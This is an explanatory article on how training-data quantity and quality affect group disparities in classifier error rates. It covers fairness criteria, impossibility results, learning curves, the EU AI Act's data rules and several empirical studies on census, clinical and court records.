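# Does more training data reduce model bias? Data quantity, data quality and discrimination by classifiers

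## What do "bias", "more data" and "data quality" mean?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications into "will repay" or "will default", or medical scans into "diseased" or "healthy". A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from past cases with known outcomes. The resulting classifier can make more errors for some groups of people than for others, or select some groups less often. Engineers often respond by collecting more data, which sometimes reduces these differences and sometimes increases them. The subject is confusing partly because "bias" has more than one technical meaning and "more data" can refer to four different things.

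We can picture the data as a table in which each row is an example, usually one person. Most columns hold features, such as income or years in the current job, and one holds the label, the recorded outcome. During training, the algorithm adjusts the classifier until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A flexible classifier can memorize the training rows, so its developers hold back other rows, called the test set, and count its errors on those. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision, such as approving above 0.5 and refusing below. The target population is the people on whom the lender or hospital will use the finished model.

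A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, that discrimination law covers. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call deleting that attribute from the data an ineffective way to prevent discrimination, because other columns often predict the deleted one well. A column that helps predict group membership, such as a postcode in a segregated city, is a proxy feature.

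### Error rates, selection rates and the group gap

A hypothetical lender applies its classifier to 200 new applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Repayment is the positive outcome and approval is the positive decision. The table includes whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never learns.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| of these, approved / refused | 48 / 12 | 24 / 16 |
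| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| of these, approved / refused | 12 / 28 | 6 / 54 |
| False negative rate | 12 of 60 = 20% | 16 of 40 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 40 = 30% | 6 of 60 = 10% |
| Selection rate (all approvals) | 60% | 30% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 48 of 60 = 80% | 24 of 30 = 80% |

The false negative rate is the share of actual positives wrongly classed as negative, here the creditworthy people whom the lender turns away. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives wrongly classed as positive, here the defaulters who get a loan. The group gap is the difference between two groups in an error rate or selection rate of the same classifier. In the table, the gap is 20 percentage points for each error rate and 30 points for approvals. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use the absolute difference in error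 rates as their "level of discrimination", but acknowledge that in some domains such a difference may not be discrimination.

Equalized odds, a fairness criterion that Hardt and his co-authors introduced, requires both error rates to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, another criterion, requires that groups receive the positive decision at the same rate, whatever the true outcomes. The invented lender fails both. The share of all its decisions that are wrong is 24% in group A and 22% in group B, so it would look harmless to anyone who checked only that measure. But creditworthy people in group B are refused twice as often as those in group A.

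Even a better classifier usually can't meet every criterion at once when the groups' base rates differ. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have, or are recorded as having, the outcome (here 60% and 40%). With different base rates, equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the lender approves defaulters as readily as good payers, which would make the classifier useless. If approval is to mean the same thing in both groups, with 80% of approved applicants repaying, the error rates have to differ.

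The second conflict follows from an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 30%, for group A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 10%, for group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Chouldechova applied this result to COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the groups' error rates had to differ at any threshold where the score had the same PPV for both.

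Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They required calibration, meaning that among people given a score of 0.7, about 70% in each group turn out positive. They also required that truly positive people receive the same average score in both groups, and that truly negative people do too. These conditions can all hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and even meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The proof assumes that the true share of positives is already known for every combination of features. Unlimited training rows would supply that knowledge but would not remove the conflict. More informative features could weaken it by bringing prediction closer to perfect.

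*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a perfectly calibrated score and two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. With a common threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 brings both of its error rates within two percentage points of the first group's, without any new data. However, by Chouldechova's identity, the share of positive predictions that are correct in the second group drops from 68.5% to about 54%.

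Someone therefore has to choose a criterion. Hardt and his co-authors object to demographic parity because a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. They think this can happen naturally when there is little training data for the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. In the table, a lender who foresaw every outcome would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. Equalized odds permits that. It also becomes easier to satisfy as predictions improve, so a decision maker held to it has a reason to collect better features and better data for every group.

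That is a fair argument for measuring bias by equalized odds in a study of data, but error rates can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on how well the classifier works. In a bail setting, the rate is the share of defendants detained among those who would not reoffend. If the pool gains defendants who would not reoffend and whom the court releases, the rate falls even though nobody already in the pool fares any better. In some circumstances, making predictions worse for a group can also lower its false positive rate. To judge whether a shrinking gap between groups is an improvement, we therefore also need to know each group's error rates.

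Error rates are also less precise when groups are small. Group B contains 40 people who would repay, so one changed decision moves its false negative rate by 2.5 percentage points. Chen and her co-authors provide significance tests for this reason. A larger test set makes the measured gap more precise, but it does not change the classifier.

### Unfairness and statistical bias

In everyday speech, a biased classifier is an unfair one. In statistics, bias is the error that remains on average because the model cannot fit the true pattern, and it need not involve groups. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship misses in the same places however many data points there are. The other components of a classifier's error are variance, which depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and noise, which no model could predict from the available features.

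A model can have either kind of bias without the other. A lender that approves everybody uses a model with high statistical bias, since it ignores every feature. But its false negative rate is 0% and its false positive rate is 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity. A model with no statistical bias makes the best prediction its features allow, but it can still refuse more good payers in one group if those features are less informative about them. Whether reducing statistical bias narrows a gap between groups depends on which group the model was fitting badly.

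### What "more data" can mean

Suppose the lender holds 10,000 past applications, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B.

The bank could get more examples from the same source by waiting a year and adding 10,000 rows from the same branches. This would double the number of rows, but group B would still make up a tenth of the table, and any fault in how the bank records repayment would remain. Chen and colleagues note one advantage: the new rows follow the same distribution as the old ones, so adding them introduces no mismatch.

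The lender could instead seek out several thousand more applicants from group B, which would change the mix of groups in the training set as well as its size. The usual reason to do this is that a group is under-represented, meaning that its share of the training set is smaller than its share of the target population. A minority group is not necessarily under-represented. If a tenth of future applicants come from group B, its proportionate share is a tenth of the training rows, though 1,000 rows may still be too few to learn from.

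Buying another bank's records adds examples from a new source. The other bank may serve a different region, or record a default after 30 days while the first waits 90, so the same column can mean slightly different things in different rows. Much of what people call "big data" is combined in this way from tables that nobody designed to fit together.

The lender could also keep the same rows and record more features per person, such as rent payments or the stability of monthly income. Of these options, only this one can make an unpredictable outcome more predictable, and only this one is relevant to the exception for perfect prediction in Kleinberg and his co-authors' theorem.

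### The parts of data quality

Data quality also has no single scale. In *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) adopt the common view that quality means fitness for a particular use, and list nine dimensions, including security and documentation. Four parts of data quality matter most for the gap between groups.

Data quality first requires correct labels, because the classifier learns to reproduce them. Label bias means that recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group, or wrong in a way that harms it more. Tools that predict reoffending usually learn from arrests, and two people who behave identically will have different records if police watch one person's neighborhood more closely. Adding rows with the same bias repeats the errors. Wrong labels also distort measurements of the classifier's errors, because a false positive rate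 computed from them is itself wrong.

A training set is unrepresentative, or has sampling bias, when the people in it differ systematically from the people the model will be used on. For example, a model for predicting diabetes might learn from records that leave out rural patients. A training set can have sampling bias even if every label in it is accurate.

A feature is informative if it helps predict the outcome, and the same feature can be informative for one group but not for another. A lender can learn a lot from the credit history of someone who has banked in the same country for decades, but very little from a recent immigrant's. Wang and her co-authors give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions, which may use patients' earlier stays but omit their access to transport, even though that also affects who comes back.

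Finally, currency is whether the data still describe the present. Fraudsters change their methods, so a fraud detector trained on old transactions gets worse even if its code stays the same.

### What European law asks of training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to train, validate and test these systems on relevant and "sufficiently representative" data. As far as possible, the data must contain no mistakes and include everything that the system's purpose calls for. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups concerned and reflect the setting in which the system will operate. Developers must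 check the data for gaps and for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases. Recital 67, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, expressly applies the quality standard to labels.

The article mentions quantity once, in a duty to assess the "availability, quantity and suitability" of the data sets needed. It sets no minimum number of examples and no maximum gap between groups, and it does not choose between equalized odds and demographic parity. EU data protection law requires personal data to be kept up to date, but Wang and her co-authors found no provision on timeliness in the AI Act.

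Measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, but data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity, health and similar information. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article allows developers, in exceptional cases, to process such information to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

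The same regulation postponed the duties in Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One of the reasons was that technical standards were late, and they still are. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as under development.

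Wang and her co-authors began recruiting in November 2024 and surveyed 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries. Asked about problems with their data, 43% named missing values, 41% poor documentation, 33% incorrect values and 30% data bias. Teams that worked on fair representation were more likely to report data bias as an unsolved problem (a correlation of about 0.58). The most likely explanation, which Wang and her co-authors also give, is that teams take up this work where the problem is already visible. The timing of respondents' concerns may matter more. For the stage of designing and collecting a data set, they named relevance 86 times and fairness 23 times, although that is when a developer decides whom the data will include.

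The survey cannot show how many teams would meet Article 10. The researchers avoided asking about compliance for fear of guarded answers, and they recruited respondents through their professional contacts and online communities. Very large organizations were over-represented. Respondents' main reason for fixing data, cited by 68%, was the effect on model performance. That motive helps fairness only if the metric used captures errors in the smaller group. Overall accuracy can miss those errors, as the loan table shows.

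## When should a larger training set narrow the gap between groups?

A larger training set narrows the gap between groups if the gap exists because the classifier was trained on too few people, and if extra examples would reduce errors more for the group that has more of them. Chen and colleagues used this idea to make the main case for collecting more data. Most earlier work on fairness changed the model instead, for example by penalizing unequal error rates during training, and often lost some accuracy as a result. Chen and colleagues argued that developers should first find out where a gap comes from, because spending money on data can sometimes both reduce the gap and improve accuracy.

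### Noise, statistical bias and variance in each group

Suppose the lender could draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and train one classifier on each. The classifiers would disagree about some applicants. For any one applicant, the optimal prediction is the likelier outcome given the recorded features, and the main prediction is the majority vote of the classifiers. Chen and colleagues take three definitions from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos:

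- Noise is the probability that the optimal prediction is wrong.
- Statistical bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal prediction, and 0 if they agree.
- Variance is the share of classifiers that disagree with the main prediction.

If an applicant's features imply a 70% chance of repaying, the optimal prediction is "will repay" and the noise is 0.3. If 80 of 100 classifiers predict repayment, the statistical bias is 0 and the variance is 0.2. A randomly chosen classifier is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.38. With a much larger training set, nearly all the classifiers would predict repayment, and the error would fall to about 0.30, the noise.

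If only 20 of the 100 classifiers predict repayment, the main prediction is no longer optimal, so the statistical bias is 1 and the expected error is 0.62. If the only effect of extra data were to make all 100 classifiers give the main prediction, the error would rise to 0.70, because the 20 that predicted repayment had been making the better prediction. The formula for yes-or-no predictions therefore subtracts variance wherever the main prediction is not optimal.

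Averaging over everyone in a group gives that group's error, and subtracting one group's error from the other's gives the gap:

error of group A = N_A + B_A + V_A

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

N, B and V are the group's average noise, statistical bias and variance terms. The equations hold for the overall error rate, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the mean squared error of numerical predictions. For yes-or-no predictions, the noise term is also weighted, because a classifier that differs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck. In the first example above, noise contributes 0.18 to the error of 0.38, and variance contributes the other 0.20.

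More training data reduces variance because the classifier depends less on which people happened to be in its training set. It does not reduce noise. If an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying given the recorded features, adding another million applicants with the same features recorded leaves that chance at 70%. Nor does more data correct the statistical bias of a model that is too simple for the true pattern. The statistical bias of very flexible algorithms may shrink, however, because they can fit finer patterns as data accumulate.

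The gap is a difference between groups, so high variance does not widen it if both groups are affected equally. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests, each a collection of decision trees that vote, on resampled versions of the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. For nearly a quarter of the defendants in the test set, the forests split almost evenly, so the prediction was close to a coin toss. But this instability was about the same in both racial groups. In census data on income, by contrast, predictions were less stable for men than for women.

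When Cooper and colleagues combined many models instead of testing one or a few, the gaps in most standard fairness data sets came close to zero. Some of the improvement came from letting the combined classifier abstain when its members disagreed, which removes many of the hardest cases from the count. But individual models trained on data from the same source still had very different group error rates. A gap measured on a single model may therefore come from chance in sampling, and a developer can reduce that part of the gap by averaging models, without collecting more data.

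### Why unequal noise leaves a gap

Chen and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that if two groups differ in noise (N_A ≠ N_B), no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets additional information or has more statistical bias or variance than the optimal classifier. The optimal classifier has neither, so its gap equals the difference in noise. Without additional information, a developer can cancel that difference only by adding statistical bias or variance for the group that is easier to predict.

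Suppose the lowest achievable error is 10% in group A and 13% in group B, and group A makes up 90% of applicants. The best classifier is wrong 10.3% of the time overall. If the lender requires equal error rates but adds no new features, both rates must be at least 13%, and the extra mistakes all fall on group A. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a general version of this bound for any non-negative loss function, so it also covers ranking and numerical prediction.

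Chen and colleagues conclude that most methods for equalizing error rates replace a difference in noise with a difference in statistical bias or variance. They think this is reasonable only if the model is already close to optimal and nobody can measure anything more useful. In a hospital, using these methods could make predictions worse for some patients without improving them for anyone else.

Noise can differ between groups even if the features have the same relationship to the outcome in both. Some combinations of features leave the outcome more uncertain than others, and those combinations may be more common in one group. Missing values can matter as well. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates discrimination inherent in the data distribution from discrimination caused by choices during model development. On standard tabular datasets, existing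 fairness methods effectively reduced the discrimination from model development. When values were missing, those methods still left much room for improvement on the discrimination inherent in the data.

Errors can also differ between groups whose data are measured equally accurately. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, studied linear regression with unlimited data, correct outcomes and equally noisy measurements for everybody. In one example, the true values average 1 in the larger group and 4 in a group half its size. A high measurement may partly reflect random error, so the best-fitting line pulls predictions toward the overall average of 2. It underestimates the smaller group by 0.55 on average and overestimates the larger one by 0.27.

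Adding group membership as a feature removes both of these average errors, but two people from different groups with the same true value and the same measurement then receive different predictions. When Khani and Liang added measurement error to real data on school students and on crime, the gap grew. It did not grow in data on law students, where the two groups had similar distributions.

### Group learning curves

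To estimate what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues use a learning curve for each group:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples from the group, α sets how much extra error a small sample causes, and β sets how fast that extra error declines as n grows. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It consists of noise plus any statistical bias that more examples cannot remove.

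Suppose both groups have α = 2 and β = 0.5, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the extra error. Group A has 9,000 examples and a floor of 0.10, and group B has 1,000 examples and a floor of 0.13.

| Examples from A / B | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.193 | 0.072 |
| 90,000 / 10,000 | 0.107 | 0.150 | 0.043 |
| 900,000 / 100,000 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.034 |
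| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.030 |

Sample size accounts for 0.042 of the original gap, and the floors account for 0.030. The first 90,000 additional rows reduce the gap by 0.029. The next 900,000 reduce it by only 0.009, and adding more similar rows can't bring it below 0.03.

The result depends on which group has the higher floor. If group A's floor is 0.13 and group B's is 0.10, the gap starts at 0.012, because B's shortage of examples and A's greater noise largely offset each other. The gap closes when the lender has about 18,000 examples from A and 2,000 from B. After that, A has the higher error and the gap grows toward 0.03, although both groups' errors fall throughout. Chen and colleagues show that the difference between two such curves can change sign at most twice.

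The answer also depends on whether we subtract error rates or divide them. If both floors were zero, a hundredfold increase in data would reduce the gap from 0.042 to 0.004, but group B's error would remain three times group A's at every size. Than prefers the ratio because a small absolute difference can be a large relative one when errors are rare. A ratio can also make trivial differences look serious, so Than stops using the relative comparison below a minimum error.

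Than also argues that limited data make disparity unavoidable even without noise. The supporting theorem is that, for any learning algorithm, there is some noise-free problem on which the expected ratio of the two groups' errors is at least 1/4. But equal errors of any meaningful size have a ratio of 1, which satisfies that bound. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of low error more clearly than a guarantee of equal error.

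The group curves are limited because each counts only its own group's examples, while a single classifier learns from everyone. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training a separate classifier for each group increased both groups' errors, since neither classifier could learn from the other group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyzes a predictor shared by two groups and finds that unequal sample sizes need not hurt the smaller group more. If the groups' features vary in the same way, sampling error is expected to increase both groups' prediction errors equally. The increases can differ if the features vary differently, even when each group has the same number of examples. The worked example is therefore most realistic where the smaller group has patterns that a classifier cannot learn from the larger group's data.

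### Three experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on income, deaths in intensive care and book ratings. For income, they used the 32,561 census records in the Adult data set to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a random forest on 80% of the records, without gender as a feature. The forest missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. It wrongly classed 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, but only 3.3% of lower-earning women.

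They then trained forests on random subsets of different sizes and averaged the results over 50 trials. The gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. MIT CSAIL's news release about the work, *Making ML systems less biased*, wrongly reports this as 40% fewer mistakes.

The forest trained on 80% of the records had a false negative gap of about 6 percentage points and a false positive gap of about 8. The fitted curves imply that unlimited census records of the same kind would reduce the false negative gap to about 4 points and leave the false positive gap at about 8. The 6-point figure is imprecise, since the margin of error for women's false negative rate alone was 6.4 points.

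Noise probably explains much of the gap that would remain. One method, which estimates noise from how often similar people have different incomes, put the lowest achievable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. A second method gave at most 4% for men, which contradicts the first method's lower bound of 10%. The direction of the difference between men and women is more trustworthy than its size, because all three methods that Chen and colleagues tried gave a higher upper bound for men.

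A classifier can produce more false negatives for women even when their data is less noisy. Only about 10% of the women in the data earned over $50,000, compared with 30% of the men, so a classifier can be right about most women by predicting a low income, but it then misses the high earners. The problem was worst among executives and managers, where the forest missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, and that more detailed job categories could help.

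The intensive-care experiment used clinical notes on 25,879 adult patients at a Boston hospital. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, used the words in the first 48 hours of notes to predict whether each patient would die in the hospital. About 71% of the patients were white and 3% were Hispanic, yet Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups. Patients recorded as "Other" had the highest. Differences in death rates do not fully explain the differences in error, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different error rates.

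Errors fell for all five groups as the training set grew, but only some of the differences between groups narrowed. Chen and colleagues sorted the notes by topic to see where the differences were largest. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that training on more patients would not help. They recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories for these patients.

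The third data set had 13,244 reviews of books by popular authors, and only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. A random forest predicted each review's rating, from 1 to 5, from its text. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Larger samples reduced both errors but did not remove the difference. However, the curves fitted to the errors leveled off at almost the same values, 0.0011 and 0.0013, so Chen and colleagues inferred that the gap was not due to noise. Adding only reviews of women's books reduced the gap much more than enlarging the whole sample did.

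Those floors are hard to believe, since they imply that enough reviews would make ratings almost perfectly predictable from text. Chen and colleagues warn that floors are difficult to estimate from limited data. The evidence that extra reviews of women's books help is stronger, because it comes from classifiers they trained. The Adult result is also a direct measurement between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, while the figures for unlimited data depend on the fitted curve.

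Other evidence on adding similar data is less encouraging. A Wisconsin study found little benefit from size, and *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) found mixed effects in newer records from the same Boston hospital. Adding more emergency admissions to a training set of emergency admissions raised accuracy by 2 percentage points for patients recorded as "Other" and 0.8 points for white patients, but lowered it by 1 point for Black patients. The paper's main experiments used test sets of 400 patients. A test set of 400 emergency patients would include about 40 Black patients, so one changed prediction would move accuracy for that group by 2.5 points. The result is too imprecise to refute the theory, but it shows that one modest increase in data may not produce the average benefit. Tan and colleagues also argue that, in practice, developers have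 usually already used all the data available from the original source.

### Using subsampling to find the cause

A developer can look for a shortage of examples before paying for any new ones. The method is to pretend that the existing data set is smaller than it is:

1. Hold out at least a fifth of the data for testing, with enough people from each group to measure its error rates.
2. Train on random subsets of the rest, for example 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 rows, and choose the model's settings afresh at each size.
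3. Repeat this many times at each size and average each group's error rates.
4. Plot the groups' errors and the gap against the number of examples, and fit the learning curves.

If the gap is still narrowing at the largest training set size, more examples of the same kind should narrow it further. If the groups' curves have flattened and remain apart, the cause is more likely to be noise or statistical bias. Trying a more flexible model helps to tell them apart, because noise is the same for every model that uses the same features. On a conference poster, Chen and colleagues paired each cause with a remedy, and the table adds what a developer would expect to see for each.

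| Cause of the gap | Effect of more examples | Effect of a more flexible model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Gap narrows | May widen the gap | More training examples |
| Statistical bias | Gap levels off | Gap narrows | A different type of model |
| Noise | Gap levels off | Little change | More informative features |

It is important to test several training-set sizes and look at each outcome separately. *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives* gives F1 scores for a small language model trained on 100 to 2,000 reports. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. For deaths classed as legal intervention, the difference in F1 between white and Black victims fell from 0.21 to 0.04. The difference between male and female victims rose from 0.25 to 0.34 at 500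 reports before falling to 0.17, so a developer who stopped at 500 would have wrongly concluded that more data widens that gap. For drive-by shootings, the difference between white and Black victims was about 0.15 with both 100 and 2,000 reports.

Subsampling all groups in proportion predicts the effect of collecting more data with the same mix of groups. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes a variation that predicts the effect of recruiting more patients from one group, by changing the number of patients from that group and keeping the rest of the data fixed. *Slice Tuner* (2020) uses a separate learning curve for each group to decide how many examples to buy for it, and can re-estimate the curves as new data arrive.

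The method works less well if errors do not follow the assumed curve. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) compiled learning curves from 265 data sets and found that about 14% departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns. The share was 28% for a basic type of neural network, but 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression, the two types of model that produced most of Chen and colleagues' results. These curves describe overall error, and a curve for a small group will usually be noisier because it is based on fewer test cases.

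Repeated training can also take a lot of computation. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) raises this objection and adds that the three-part decomposition depends on the chosen algorithm, type of model and sample size. The paper instead estimates the disparity in the relationship between features and outcomes, with a confidence interval, so the result is not specific to one fitted model. This suits an organization that wants to know whether a data source will keep producing unequal models, but a developer who wants to know whether another 10,000 rows would help a particular classifier still needs a learning curve.

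A classifier may still have too little data for some purposes even when its curve is flat. Average error can settle while predictions for particular people remain unstable, as Cooper and colleagues found with COMPAS. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) criticize guidelines for clinical models that predict continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, for a similar reason. The guidelines are designed to give accurate estimates across a population but do not explicitly require precise predictions for individual patients.

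Subsampling also relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis, and their definitions of noise, statistical bias and variance all compare predictions with the recorded label. If a bank had wrongly recorded some of group B's repaid loans as defaults, the learning curves could show the gap closing while the classifier kept refusing more good payers in group B.

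## What happens to discrimination when a training set is enlarged from the same source?

More data from the same source should narrow a gap between groups only to the extent that variance caused the gap. Chen and colleagues found that the gap narrowed in their census data, but in most other experiments on training-set size it grew or hardly changed. The experiments used different models and measures, on populations with very different amounts of inequality, which explains much of the disagreement.

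### Wisconsin court records

In the largest of these experiments, *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) collected about 1.5 million criminal convictions in Wisconsin from 2000 to 2018 and tried to predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years of the judgment. About 65% of the cases involved white defendants, whose recorded reoffending rate was 40%, and 23% involved Black defendants, whose rate was 46%.

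The experiment used two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up the results of many decision trees. Both used the defendant's sex, age at judgment, age at first offense, type of offense and number of earlier offenses, but not race. The table gives their results after training on 70% of the cases. A positive prediction here means "high risk", so a false positive harms the defendant.

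| | Logistic regression, white / Black | XGBoost, white / Black |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 14.8% / 16.7% | 21.6% / 24.5% |
| False negative rate | 63.3% / 62.4% | 51.1% / 47.9% |
| Share classed as high risk | 23.6% / 26.4% | 32.6% / 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.6% / 62.1% | 66.5% / 64.6% |

Li and colleagues tested the effect of size by setting aside a fifth of the cases and drawing random training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 from the rest. They averaged the results over 300 samples. For logistic regression, neither accuracy nor any of the gaps changed. For XGBoost, the smallest training sets gave the largest gap in false positive rates but the smallest gaps in false negative rates and selection rates. Most of these differences were below one percentage point.

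We would expect this if variance was already low at 1,000 cases. Logistic regression had only about ten weights to estimate, and its accuracy did not improve with 500 times as much data. The gaps between Black and white defendants were also only a few points to begin with, so more data could not have reduced them by much.

The averages don't show how much individual classifiers vary. Li and colleagues measured each gap as a signed difference between the Black and white rates, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out when averaged across the 300 samples. A developer who trains one classifier on 1,000 cases may get a gap well above or below the average.

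The experiment on size compared only Black and white defendants, and size may matter more for other groups. Native American defendants had the highest false positive rate in the full data, 32.7% with XGBoost, compared with 20.2% for Hispanic defendants. Native American defendants make up about 4% of the cases, so a training set of 1,000 would contain roughly 43 of them.

### Changing the mix of groups and the age of the records

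Li and colleagues also tested whether the composition of the training set mattered more than its size. They deleted cases at random to create five altered training sets:

- one with about a third as many white defendants as Black defendants, which reverses the original imbalance
- one with equal numbers of white and Black defendants
- one with equal base rates, made by deleting Black defendants who reoffended
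- one with a 12-point difference in base rates instead of 6, made by deleting white defendants who reoffended
- one with equal numbers of white and Black defendants among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders

The researchers repeated each deletion 30 times and tested the classifiers both on data with the altered mix and on the untouched fifth of the cases. The last of these training sets produced the widest gaps, although it looks the fairest because its two groups match in size and base rate. XGBoost had wider gaps than logistic regression in all five cases and was not much more accurate.

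Li and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but one possibility is the decision threshold. Raising the white base rate to match the Black one increases the overall share of reoffenders in the training set, so more defendants of both races will score above 0.5. In the table above, XGBoost classifies more people as high risk than logistic regression does and has wider gaps.

A court system can also enlarge a data set by going further back in time. To see what older records do, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on two consecutive years of cases, tested them on cases from a few years later, and repeated this for 14 periods. The false positive gap fell from about 8 points in the earliest period to less than 2 points in the latest. AUC hardly changed. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.)

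The test cases changed along with the training cases in that comparison, and the difference in base rates between groups shrank over the same years. Li and colleagues therefore also tested all 14 classifiers on one fixed sample from the whole period, and those trained on older cases still had much wider gaps.

Incomplete records may be the reason. The archive has fewer cases from the early decades, so a defendant convicted in 2000 seems to have a shorter criminal history than a similar defendant convicted in 2018. On average, defendants in the 2018 data have about four times as many recorded earlier offenses as those in the 2000 data. A classifier trained on the early cases learns how risk relates to an undercounted history, so its predictions are less accurate for people whose histories are more complete. Early cases would be the easiest to add from this archive, and adding them would be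 the most likely to widen the gap.

### Small samples can hide a large gap

The gaps in Wisconsin were small, but size seems to have a very different effect in a highly unequal population. In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) compared the gap after training on a small sample with the gap after training on the largest available sample, using benchmark data sets that included the Adult census records and COMPAS. They drew 30 training sets at each size, with sizes from 10 to 2,000 for COMPAS, and tested the classifiers on much larger data sets.

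They then altered the data to make the groups extremely unequal. In one version of Adult, 90% of men and only 10% of women had the positive outcome. On nearly every measure, the gap now grew as the training set grew. A small sample understated the gap by as much as 38 percentage points. When both groups had a positive rate of 50%, the size of the training set had almost no effect.

To find out why, Zhioua and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's predictions. Sex contributed little in classifiers trained on few rows, but its contribution and the gap both increased with the size of the training set.

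A simple calculation shows how the gap and the accuracy can rise together. Suppose half the people are men, 90% of men and 10% of women have the positive outcome, and a classifier has learned only the link between sex and outcome. In a share w of cases, it predicts the positive outcome for men and the negative outcome for women, and in the rest it guesses at random.

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.4w

false positive rate = (1 + w)/2 for men and (1 − w)/2 for women

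gap in false positive rates = w

If more data moves w from 0.2 to 0.9, the classifier's accuracy rises from 58% to 86%, but the gap grows from 20 points to 90, so the classifier becomes much more discriminatory.

This is consistent with the theory that extra data reduces variance. As variance falls, a classifier gets closer to the best prediction its features allow, and in this population the best prediction depends heavily on sex. The small-sample classifier treats men and women more equally because it has not yet learned that pattern. So a company that finds only a small gap in a prototype trained on 200 rows can't assume that the finished system will have a small gap too.

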